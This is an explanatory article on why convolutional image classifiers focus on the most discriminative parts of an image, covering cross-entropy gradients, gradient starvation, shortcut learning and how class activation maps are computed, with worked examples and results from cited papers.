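# Why convolutional image classifiers rely on the most discriminative parts of an image, and what visualisation shows about it

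## Image classifiers, labels and discriminative features

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "heron" or "pickup truck". It is usually a neural network trained on a large collection of photographs that people have already labelled. Much of the research on this subject uses ImageNet, which supplies about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. Such a network often bases its answer on a small part of the object, or on something next to it. This happens because of how the network gets from pixels to a name, and how success is measured in training.

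The running example is an invented photograph of a swimming water bird, labelled with the name of its species. The bird's head has markings that no other species in the collection has, but its plain brown body looks like that of several others. Water fills the rest of the frame.

### From pixels to a name

A computer represents the photograph as a grid of numbers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) describes a network whose input grid is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer has 96 filters. A filter, or channel, is a small set of learned weights (here 7 × 7 × 3 = 147) that slides across the image, in this case two pixels at a time. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image matches the filter's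 pattern, and the network sets negative sums to zero. One filter's responses at all positions form a grid called a feature map. Max pooling then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

The second layer's filters slide across the first layer's feature maps instead of the pixels, so they respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Each later layer builds on the one before it in the same way. The fifth layer of this network produces 256 feature maps, each only 13 by 13 cells.

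Every cell in a feature map has a receptive field, the area of the input image that can influence it. The field widens with each layer. In Zeiler and Fergus's network it is 7 pixels wide in the first layer and, calculated from the filter sizes and step lengths, 139 pixels wide in the fifth, more than half the width of the image. The field of a fifth-layer cell centred on the bird's head may therefore also include its neck, some of its body and a lot of water. The fields of neighbouring fifth-layer cells are only 16 pixels apart, so they overlap almost entirely.

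Networks differ in how they process the last feature maps. Zeiler and Fergus's network passed them to two large, fully connected layers. Modern classifiers widely use global average pooling (GAP) instead (Karjauv, 2026, *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*). GAP replaces each feature map with its average over all positions, so 256 maps become 256 numbers. The average is the same whether a strong response is at the top left of the map or the bottom right.

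A linear layer then turns the averages into one score per class. For class *k* it multiplies each average *h* by a weight that belongs to that class and adds a constant:

z_k = w_k1·h_1 + w_k2·h_2 + … + w_k256·h_256 + b_k

The score z_k is the logit of the class. A positive weight makes a feature map count as evidence for the class, and a negative weight makes it count against. Logits can be any size, so a function called softmax converts them to probabilities that add up to 1:

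p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example with six classes, in which the logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become probabilities of 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The ratio of two classes' probabilities is p_a / p_b = exp(z_a − z_b), where z_a and z_b are their logits, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A feature map that adds the same amount to every logit therefore doesn't change the probabilities.

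Classifiers are usually trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a measure of error equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In the example, the loss is −log 0.74, or about 0.3, if the fifth class is correct, and −log 0.10, or about 2.3, if the fourth is. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. These adjustments apply to the filters as well as the linear layer, so training determines which patterns the filters respond to, without anyone choosing them.

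### What the label leaves out

For the loss calculation, the label of the water-bird photograph is a list with a 1 for the correct species and a 0 for every other class. The list doesn't record where the bird is, how far it extends or which pixels are water. Karjauv gives the example of an ImageNet photograph whose only label is "garden spider", though it may also contain a web, leaves and background textures.

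Recording an object's position as well as its name takes a good deal of extra work. In *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022) built a set of animal photographs with a rectangle around each animal. They used it to test weakly supervised localisation, which means locating an object with a network trained only on image-level labels. Five researchers checked about 65,000 images that already had rectangles and accepted only 51% of them. The team used the rectangles to tune and test the method, and trained the classifier on 138,000 photographs labelled only with names.

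Karjauv points out that standard classifiers also have no class for "background". Every cell of the last feature maps goes into the average, including the cells over open water, and the filters' responses there can count for or against some species. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so a filter that responds to ripples reduces the loss as much as one that responds to head markings if both raise that probability by the same amount.

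### Discriminative and generative models

The classifier described so far is a discriminative model, which learns p(label | image), the probability of each label given the image. A generative model learns p(image | label), the probability of the image given the label. It then classifies the image using Bayes' rule, multiplying p(image | label) by how common each label is and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

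In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) illustrate the difference between generative and discriminative models with photographs of dogs and cats. A generative model has to capture what dogs and cats look like, well enough to draw one. If every dog in the training photographs wears a collar and no cat does, a discriminative model can separate the classes perfectly by the collar, and may contain little else about either animal. Another textbook, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), describes telling German from Portuguese either by listening for the features that differ or by learning to speak both languages. Only someone who speaks both could notice that a Finnish text is neither.

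A little algebra shows why the two kinds of model differ in this way. Divide the water-bird photograph into the head and the rest. Then

p(image | species) = p(head | species) × p(rest | head, species)

Suppose the other species in the list have the same brown body and swim on the same water, so that, once the head is known, the rest of the picture is equally probable under every species. The last factor is then the same for all of them and cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the results, so the probability of the species depends on the head alone. A discriminative model can therefore reach exactly the right probabilities while ignoring the body and water, and learning more about the body would not lower its loss. For a generative model, the factor does not cancel during training, because the model is trained to make the photographs themselves probable. Modelling feathers or ripples poorly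 raises its loss on every image.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative image classifiers from diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Their method adds random noise to a photograph, has the network estimate that noise for each candidate label, and picks the label with the smallest error. The error covers the whole picture, so the network has to learn more than a few convenient features during training. Li and colleagues note, however, that a model that has learned every feature may not weigh them all equally when it classifies. They also say that such classifiers currently need too much computation to be practical, since each image requires many passes through the network for each class.

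The algebra shows only that a discriminative model can ignore most of the bird. Whether it does depends on how training proceeds, and in practice the body is rarely so uninformative.

### How the rival classes decide what is discriminative

A feature is discriminative if its presence changes the relative probability of the classes in the training set, whether or not it lies on the object. Whether a feature such as a bird's beak is discriminative therefore depends on the training photographs and the list of classes, as well as on the bird itself.

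In an invented example, the distinctive head is visible in 80% of the photographs of the species (in the rest, the bird is diving or has its head under a wing), the body in all of them and water in 90%. The test set has an equal number of photographs of the species and of one rival class. A classifier that uses only one part names the species when that part is visible and the rival otherwise. The table shows the share of correct answers for each part, first with similar brown water birds as the rival and then with cars.

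| Part | Our species | Other water birds | Cars | Right answers against water birds | Right answers against cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive head | 80% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Brown feathered body | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Water | 90% | 90% | 4% | 50% | 93% |

Only the head helps distinguish the bird from other water birds; the body and the water do no better than chance. The body is the best single clue for distinguishing the same photographs of the bird from photographs of cars, and the water is more useful than the head. The water, though not part of the bird, would also work well for distinguishing it from brown woodland birds.

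In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) used a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird, that a trained network had classified correctly. An ordinary heatmap for "spoonbill" highlighted the body. A second heatmap, for the question "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", highlighted the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in a flamingo. They computed it from the change the network would need in order to answer "flamingo". Alternative classes that look very different from the correct one tend to produce similar heatmaps. For a photograph of a bullmastiff, most of the 999 other ImageNet classes produced a heatmap centred on the dog's face, while the boxer, a similar breed, shifted it to the snout. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) extends the spoonbill example with a fox as the alternative, which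 highlights all the bird's body parts, though the paper presents this as a toy illustration.

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, make the same point with vehicles. Wheels, a hood and headlights all support "truck", but only the flatbed supports "truck" over "car". Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divided the difference between two classes' logits among automatically extracted visual concepts. Across a range of ImageNet class pairs, they found pair-specific behaviour that single-class scores had missed.

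All these studies query a trained network in different ways. Cole and colleagues instead changed the list of classes. They kept the same animal photographs but replaced the 500 species names with successively broader groups (317 genera, then families, 61 orders and so on up to phyla), and trained a new classifier each time. The heatmaps changed with the labels. With phyla, the highlighted areas were fragmented and far less of the activation fell on the animal, yet the classifier still identified the phylum very accurately. Cole and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted to characteristics of the whole scene, such as land versus water, which is plausible but only inferred from the maps.

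Cole and colleagues found that the rectangles they derived from the maps tended to be larger than the animal, and came closer to its true size as the labels became broader. These measurements cast doubt on the idea, which many researchers had assumed, that finer labels lead to smaller highlighted parts.

In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) analysed a small convolutional network with average pooling. In their artificial data, each broad class has one common feature and each of its subclasses has a rarer one of its own. They proved that training on broad labels teaches the network only the common features well, whereas training on fine labels teaches it the rarer ones too. The proof assumes that features are equally strong and uncorrelated, which is not true of real photographs. The result still fits the running example, because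 a network can separate birds from cars without learning the head markings of one species.

### Filters, classifiers and maps

Researchers have two main ways of checking what a trained network does with an image. They can show where its activations are high, usually as a heatmap laid over the image. Zeiler and Fergus, who projected single activations back to the pixels, noted early on that discriminative training makes such pictures show the discriminative parts. Researchers can also cover part of the image, for instance with a grey square, and see whether the network's prediction changes.

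What the filters respond to, what the classifier uses and what a heatmap shows can all differ. Suppose one filter responds strongly to ripples, so its feature map has high values all over the water in the bird's photograph. If the linear layer gives this feature map the same weight for every class, the ripples raise all the logits equally, and the classifier does not use them to choose a class. A heatmap that adds up all the feature maps would still show the water in bright colours. Conversely, a faint response with a large weight can decide between two species but be almost invisible on the heatmap's colour scale.

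## Why the classification loss favours a few strong features

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient of the loss, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The gradients for the linear layer and the filters are computed from the gradient for the logits, which therefore indicates a good deal about which features training will strengthen.

### Predicted probability minus target

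Let y be the correct class. Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

If one logit z_k rises slightly, the logarithm on the right rises at the rate exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), which is p_k. The term −z_y falls at the rate 1 if k is the correct class and otherwise stays the same. So

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

where the target t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. In the earlier six-class example, if the fifth class (probability 0.74) is correct, the gradients are 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, −0.26 and 0.01. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the fifth logit up and the others down, the fourth most of all.

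These six numbers always add up to zero, because the probabilities and the targets each add up to 1. Suppose that one filter responds to feathers and that every class gives its feature map the same weight w. A slightly stronger response then raises every logit equally, and the loss changes at the rate w × [(p_1 − t_1) + … + (p_K − t_K)] = 0, so training does not adjust the filter. Changes to the linear layer cannot easily fix this. The gradient for a class's weight on this feature map is (p_k − t_k) × h, where h is the average response, and these gradients also add up to zero across the classes. Training can therefore shift weight from one species to another but cannot raise the weights of all species together. Detecting feathers does not lower the loss when every class is a bird, though it would if some classes were cars.

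The other consequence concerns time. With two classes, call the correct logit minus the wrong one the margin, m. The gap between the target and the predicted probability, known as the residual, is

1 − p_y = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

This is 0.5 at margin 0, 0.12 at margin 2 and 0.007 at margin 5. An image at margin 5 therefore affects the weights about 75 times less than it did at margin 0, whichever feature made the network so confident. If the head markings alone have brought a photograph of the bird to margin 5, that photograph does very little to strengthen the network's response to its other features. With the hinge loss, by contrast, the gradient keeps its full size until an image reaches a set margin. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) found that networks learn a simplified task much faster with the hinge loss than with cross-entropy.

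Both consequences follow from algebra alone and hold for any network that ends in softmax and cross-entropy. They don't determine which feature first brings the image to a large margin.

### Two redundant features

A small invented example partly explains why. Two features each identify the class perfectly, but one is three times as strong as the other. Images of one class have the values (3, 1) and images of the other have (−3, −1). A linear classifier gives the features weights w_1 and w_2, so the margin of every image is 3w_1 + w_2. Both weights start at zero.

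Each training step changes the weights by the learning rate (the step size) times the residual times (3, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step produces weights of 0.15 and 0.05. The residual then drops from 0.5 to 0.38, so the next step is smaller, but it still points in the direction (3, 1). The weights therefore stay in the ratio 3 to 1 throughout training. Since they multiply features of 3 and 1, their contributions to the logit are in the ratio 9 to 1.

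At a margin of 5, the strong feature contributes 4.5 and the weak one 0.5. The classifier still gives the correct class a probability of 99% when the weak feature is hidden, but only 62% when the strong one is. The weak feature alone is enough to identify the class every time, so the classifier still uses it, but less than it could.

In a real network the filters and the linear layer change together, which widens the gap. Suppose that each feature reaches the logit through two successive weights, and that all four weights start at 0.1. Each weight grows in proportion to its partner and to the feature's strength, so an early lead compounds. With very small steps, the strong feature contributes about 4.945 and the weak one 0.055 by the time the margin reaches 5, a ratio of roughly 90 to 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived the same mutual growth for a network with one hidden layer, where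 learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. They could solve the equations exactly only under strong assumptions, such as that all images of a class are identical or have nothing in common.

A feature's "strength" here means the size of the numbers it passes to the weights. A strong feature isn't necessarily reliable, and it may cover only a small part of the object.

### Gradient starvation

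Tachet des Combes and colleagues also coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where the most frequent features in a training set prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formalised the idea as a theorem in *Gradient Starvation* and tested it on images.

Their opening example is a toy problem in which a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points, arranged in a plane as two interlocking crescents. In one version, no straight line could divide the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just divide them, with a gap of 0.1. The network then separated the classes by horizontal position alone. Its boundary ran very close to the points, though a curved one would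 have left much more room. Longer training, several standard regularisers, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

For the theorem, the team defined starvation by what happens at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the network's final response to feature 2. The linear example behaves this way at any fixed margin: with strengths of 3 and 1 the weak feature supplies 10% of the margin, but with strengths of 5 and 1 it supplies only about 4%. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that the same happens in a much wider setting, provided that

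- the network is so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights,
- there are two classes and two features, which overlap slightly in the training examples,
- the loss is cross-entropy plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

The stronger feature then always starves the weaker one, reducing the network's response to it. The theorem does not establish that this response falls to zero, or how large the reduction is. Its "features" are mathematical directions calculated from how the network's outputs depend on its weights, so they need not correspond to parts such as a head or a wing.

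The same analysis suggested a remedy that also tests the explanation. In the equations, replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits stops the features from affecting one another, so if this coupling causes the problem, the penalty should remove it. The researchers called this method spectral decoupling and tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, by training a 50-layer network to tell blond from dark hair. Only 0.85% of the 162,000 training images showed blond men, so a person's apparent gender was a useful clue to hair colour. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% in the worst group, the blond men. With the penalty, overall accuracy fell to 91.6% and worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%.

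Part of that gain seems to come from a weak baseline. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the same comparison after tuning the learning rate and weight decay for worst-group accuracy. Ordinary training then reached 72.8% and the logit penalty 81.4%, a gain of about 9 points instead of 43.

In another test, Pezeshki and colleagues coloured handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and gave one label to 0 to 4 and another to 5 to 9. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test, worse than guessing, while one trained with the penalty scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because the experimenters had deliberately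 made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict a label at most 75% of the time. Colour was the better clue in training, and even an ideal learner would have used it. The experimenters also used the test data to choose the settings of every method.

In a follow-up on the same networks, the ordinary network and the penalised one both scored 9.4% when shown colour without digits, so both had learned the colour rule. But only the ordinary network was completely confident in it, so shape could prevail in the penalised network when digit and colour disagreed. The penalty changed how much weight colour carried in the network's decision.

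### The loss never reaches zero

However, cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep changing, and a network trained for long enough might still learn the features that received little gradient early on.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent makes a linear classifier's weights grow without limit if some set of weights can classify every training example correctly. The weights grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and their direction settles on the maximum-margin solution, which gives the hardest example the largest margin possible for weights of a given total size. This happens because, as margins grow, the residuals of easy examples shrink much faster than those of hard ones, until only the hardest examples still influence the weights. They also proved a version for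 multiple classes.

They also showed the effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the size of the last layer's weights doubled. The error on new images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, so training kept improving the network even after the training loss was already low.

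This weakens the claim that strong features permanently stop the others from being learned. In the bird example, one in five photographs of the species does not show the head. Those photographs keep a large residual, and if anything else in them separates the species from its rivals, training will keep strengthening the response to it.

Longer training doesn't make the classifier rely more on redundant features, though. The margin grows like a logarithm, so going from margin 5 to margin 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5 did. The maximum-margin solution is also no more evenly split between the features than the early one. In the example with strengths of 3 and 1, the smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are 0.3 and 0.1, so the features contribute 0.9 and 0.1 to the margin, the same 9 to 1 split as before.

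Puli and colleagues argued that the pursuit of large margins is itself a cause of reliance on shortcuts. In their artificial data, one feature always gives the right label. A second feature, the shortcut, is ten times as large but right only 90% of the time, and 298 more inputs are pure noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, with a loss of about one billionth. On test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, it scored below 40%. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. The team proved that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when the exceptions are few, the noise inputs numerous enough and the shortcut large enough. This happens because using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions requires smaller weights than relying on the perfect feature.

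Their result also exposes a gap in the earlier theory, because the logit penalty works on this data even though an assumption behind the starvation theorem fails there. Puli and colleagues argue instead that the penalty works because it pushes all examples towards the same margin, which only the perfect feature can provide. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird.

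Margins do not fully explain the bias either. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied linear networks on clustered data in which most examples carry the shortcut and a few contradict it. They trained with squared error, which does not favour ever larger margins, and the common clusters still dominated. When the cluster centres have length 1 and lie at right angles, the weight on a cluster's direction is π / (s + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and s is the average scatter within clusters. With s = 0.5, a cluster holding 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one holding 2.5% gets 0.05. Without scatter, both would get 1. Strong logit penalties lead to the same proportions as squared error, so they do not remove this bias. These results are consistent with those of Puli and colleagues, whose perfect feature has no scatter.

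The theorems so far cover linear classifiers or networks that behave like them. Soudry and colleagues could extend theirs to deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer while the rest stays fixed. They also showed that the popular optimiser Adam need not find the maximum-margin solution even in a linear problem. Applying any of this to a full convolutional network and to parts of a bird is a conjecture, though some evidence supports it. Lim and colleagues split the output of small convolutional networks into components learned quickly and components learned slowly, and mapped the parts of the image to which each was sensitive. The fast components focused on the background in Waterbirds, and on the edges of the face or the background instead of the hair in CelebA.

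### Simple features come first

Simplicity also gives a feature an advantage, as strength and frequency do. Networks tend to settle on simple rules even when more complex ones are available, which researchers call simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 with a test that *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Networks of many kinds based their answers entirely on the digit. Changing the photograph made no difference, and using larger networks, adding regularisation or combining several networks did not help.

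When the later work isolates the top-ranked components of trained networks, these do respond to the photographs. A network's filters can therefore carry information about a car that the classifier's weights never use to produce the answer.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks relied on a few low-frequency components of images, which are broad, smooth changes in brightness, even though fine detail predicted the label better. The networks could learn from the fine detail once the low-frequency components no longer competed with it, as expected under starvation.

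*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent, including smoothness and low sensitivity to changes in the input. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity describes early training but does not explain why networks fail to learn better features later. In their example, the shortcut and the perfect feature are equally simple and differ only in size and reliability.

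### The information-bottleneck account

A different explanation comes from research on weakly supervised semantic segmentation, which tries to outline objects pixel by pixel using only image-level labels. Most methods start from a class activation map, a heatmap made by adding up the last feature maps using one class's weights. These maps tend to cover only part of the object. In *Reducing Information Bottleneck for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2021) attributed this partial coverage to the last step of the network.

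Lee and colleagues start from the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good classifier compresses its input as much as possible while keeping what it needs to predict the label. Each layer sees only the output of the layer before, so later layers can't recover information about the image that an earlier one has lost. They proposed that most of the relevant information loss occurs at the end, where a sigmoid or softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The sigmoid flattens out at both ends, so beyond a certain point extra evidence hardly changes its output.

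To see where the network loses information, they trained one with five convolutional layers and one final layer to tell handwritten 2s from 8s. In 10% of the images they added a shape at a random position: a circle beside a 2 or a square beside an 8. Then they measured, layer by layer, how sensitive the network's responses were to each pixel. Sensitivity to the empty background dropped between the first and second layers. Sensitivity to the digit and to the added shape declined gradually through the convolutional layers. At the final layer, sensitivity to the shape almost vanished, while more of the sensitivity to the digit remained.

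The added shapes are discriminative in the sense used here, since a circle appears only with a 2, although Lee and colleagues call them non-discriminative. They are also rare, and redundant because the digit is always present. The fading residual would lead to the same outcome without any theory of compression, because once the network can classify the image confidently from the digit, using the circle as well barely reduces the loss.

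The measurement also fits that interpretation better. The researchers calculated the final layer's sensitivity from the logit, before the sigmoid is applied, so the sigmoid can only have removed the circle during training, through the gradients that shaped the weights.

Their remedy supports this explanation. They first trained a classifier in the usual way, then fine-tuned it briefly for each image with a loss that has no sigmoid. This loss falls at a constant rate as the logit of each class present rises, until the logit reaches 600. The gradient therefore doesn't shrink when the network is confident. The loss also doesn't penalise high logits for absent classes, so the network can use evidence that several classes share. In the digit experiment, sensitivity to both the digit and the added shape rose during fine-tuning, while sensitivity to the background stayed about the same.

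This loss works only as a second stage of training. The team showed in the paper's appendix that a network trained with it from the start breaks down within a few iterations, as the loss falls towards minus infinity. They also changed the pooling during fine-tuning to average only the positions with low scores on the heatmap, which kept the strongest regions from growing stronger.

The results on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, are given as mean intersection over union. This score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over the classes.

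| First outline, taken from the heatmap | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 48.8 |
| Fine-tuned for each image, sigmoid kept | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuned without sigmoid, ordinary pooling | 54.8 |
| Fine-tuned without sigmoid, new pooling | 56.5 |

Adapting the network to each image helps a little, and most of the remaining improvement comes from the new loss. The maps covered more of the objects without spreading much further into the background. They found 78.9% of object pixels, up from 66.4% with the baseline method, and the share of highlighted pixels that belonged to an object rose slightly, from 66.0% to 67.3%. A segmentation network trained on the improved outlines scored 68.3 on the validation images, compared with 63.5 for the baseline and 73.7 for a method trained with boxes around the objects. On the larger MS COCO dataset, the gain was smaller, from 41.4 to 43.8.

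The fix works, but it tests the loss more than the bottleneck theory, because it removes the fading gradient and the supposed bottleneck at the same time. The fuller heatmaps also come from altered networks, so they don't show what the original classifier relied on.

The theory behind the account is in dispute. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported that networks first take in information about their inputs and later compress it. According to Lee and colleagues, Saxe and colleagues countered that this compression appears mainly in networks whose internal functions flatten at both ends, and not with ReLU, the function that sets negative sums to zero in the internal layers of most image classifiers. If so, compression is not a general law of how networks learn. Lee and colleagues infer that if only functions that flatten at both ends compress, researchers should look for compression in the final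 layer of a modern classifier. That remains a conjecture, supported by one toy experiment and a method that gives better outlines.

### When networks abandon a shortcut

Networks do sometimes move from an easy feature to a better one, and two studies from 2026 try to predict when.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, looked at the amount of training data. They treat learning as writing the shortest possible description of the labels. The total length is the cost of describing the rule, plus the number of images times the average cost of correcting the rule's mistakes. Suppose that a colour rule costs 100 bits and another 0.5 bits per image, while a shape rule costs 1,000 bits and only 0.1 bits per image. With few images the colour rule gives the shorter description, but beyond 2,250 images the shape rule does. (These figures are invented.)

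The team tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits, training new networks on datasets of different sizes. As the datasets grew, the networks gradually shifted from relying on colour to relying on shape. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all versions of the task. But more data did not always help. In one version, each image also had a small pattern along its edge that predicted the label very well but required the network to memorise many different patterns. With enough data, the networks switched from the digit's shape to these patterns. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses entirely separate features, which real photographs seldom allow, and the evidence comes from an artificial task.

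Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, studied how long a network takes to move from a shortcut to a better solution during training. Their explanation relies on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If the shortcut needs large weights and the better solution needs smaller ones, this shrinking should eventually cause the switch. They proved that the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two solutions' squared sizes, divided by the rate of shrinking. For example, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a tenfold reduction would take about 23,000 steps. Too little weight decay should leave the shortcut in place, and too much should prevent learning.

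The theorem assumes that both solutions fit the training data with zero loss, which cross-entropy never reaches. The paper is also inconsistent about its central assumption. It defines shortcut solutions as the ones with larger weights, but then assumes their weights are smaller to explain why networks find them first.

Its experiments gave mixed results. The researchers put a coloured border around each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied how often the colour matched the class. After training, they tested the networks on photographs without borders. Accuracy was 78% when the colour had matched in half of the training images, 75% when it had matched in 80% of them, and about 58% when it had matched in 95%. When the colour had always matched, accuracy was 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. This last result is expected from the gradient, because the border indicated the correct class in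 every training image.

The effect of weight decay was less clear. In two of the larger networks, a medium amount gave the best accuracy, as the theory predicts. In the small network used for most of the tests, the weakest settings did best, with 58% to 69% accuracy against 55% to 58% for medium ones, although shortcuts should persist at the weakest settings according to the theory. The predicted link between weight decay and the length of the delay did not appear on these images either. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% regardless of weight decay. Truong and Truong suggest that the background in Waterbirds images affects features at every level of the network, so the shortcut and the better solution do not separate cleanly by size.

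## How class activation maps are computed

Many of the heatmaps described so far come from the class activation mapping (CAM) family of methods. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for networks that end in global average pooling and a single linear layer. In such a network, the map shows exactly how much each position contributes to one class's logit.

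### From logit to map

Let f_i(x, y) be the response of filter i at position (x, y) on a grid of Z cells. With the averages written out, the earlier formula for the logit becomes

z_k = Σ_i w_ki × [(1/Z) × Σ_xy f_i(x, y)] + b_k

Averaging and weighting are both linear, so the total is the same in either order. Weighting first gives

z_k = (1/Z) × Σ_xy M_k(x, y) + b_k, where M_k(x, y) = Σ_i w_ki × f_i(x, y)

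M_k is the class activation map of class k. Each cell holds a local score for the class, and the logit is the average of these scores plus a constant. Zhou and colleagues set the constant to zero, which had little or no effect on accuracy, and used sums instead of averages, which changes only the scale.

Suppose the last grid for the water-bird photograph has four cells, and the network has two filters, one for head markings and one for brown feathers. For the bird's species, the head filter has a weight of 6 and the feather filter has a weight of 1.

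| Cell | Head filter | Body filter | Local score for the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (head) | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| Top right (water) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left (body) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Bottom right (body) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The linear layer computes a logit of 6 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 8 from the averages. The average of the local scores is also 8. The head contributes three quarters of the logit and the body one quarter.

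A cell scores highly for a class only where a filter responds and the classifier gives that filter a large weight for that class. The map breaks the class score down exactly by cell in the last convolutional grid, but not by pixel in the image, because each cell depends on its whole receptive field. A high score in the top left therefore does not prove that the pixels there produced it.

### From grid to picture

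Several more steps turn this small grid into a heatmap or a box. According to *FAME* (2026), later methods usually divide the map by its maximum, then enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells. Many also set negative scores to zero first. To draw a box, Zhou and colleagues kept the regions above 20% of the map's maximum and enclosed the largest connected one.

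| Step | Result in the example | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Set negative scores to zero | No change, as this map has none | Evidence against the class |
| Divide by the maximum | 1, 0, 0.17, 0.17 | The size of the logit |
| Enlarge to the size of the image | Smooth transitions between the cells | Little, but the added detail is artificial |
| Colour | Bright head, faint body | Small differences, which become hard to see |
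| Keep scores above 20% of the maximum | Only the head remains | The body, and all differences within the kept area |
| Draw a box round the largest region | A box round the head | The region's shape, and any other regions |

The threshold here is 4.8, so the body disappears even though it contributes a quarter of the logit. Halving every weight would halve the logit and make the network less confident, but the picture would stay the same, because the map is rescaled so that its brightest point has the value 1.

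Enlargement can also make a map look more precise than it is. The grid in Zhou and colleagues' best network has 14 × 14 cells, so when it is stretched over a 224 × 224 pixel image, 196 numbers determine the colours of about 50,000 pixels. A smooth outline that seems to follow the bird's neck therefore comes largely from the interpolation.

### The original results

GoogLeNet-GAP was a modified version of Google's GoogLeNet classifier. The researchers removed its last layers, added a layer of 1,024 filters followed by average pooling, and trained it on ImageNet's labels without bounding boxes. For each image, they took five predictions from the network and drew a box for each one. A prediction counted as a correct localisation only if its label was right and its box overlapped the true box enough.

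The network's five guesses left out the correct name for 13.2% of the validation images, but its localisation error was 43.0%, so about a third of the images it named correctly had no correct box. On the separate test images, the localisation error was 42.9%, which fell to 37.1% when the researchers chose the boxes by a hand-made rule. Two networks trained with boxes, the older AlexNet and the original GoogLeNet, had errors of 34.2% and 26.7% respectively.

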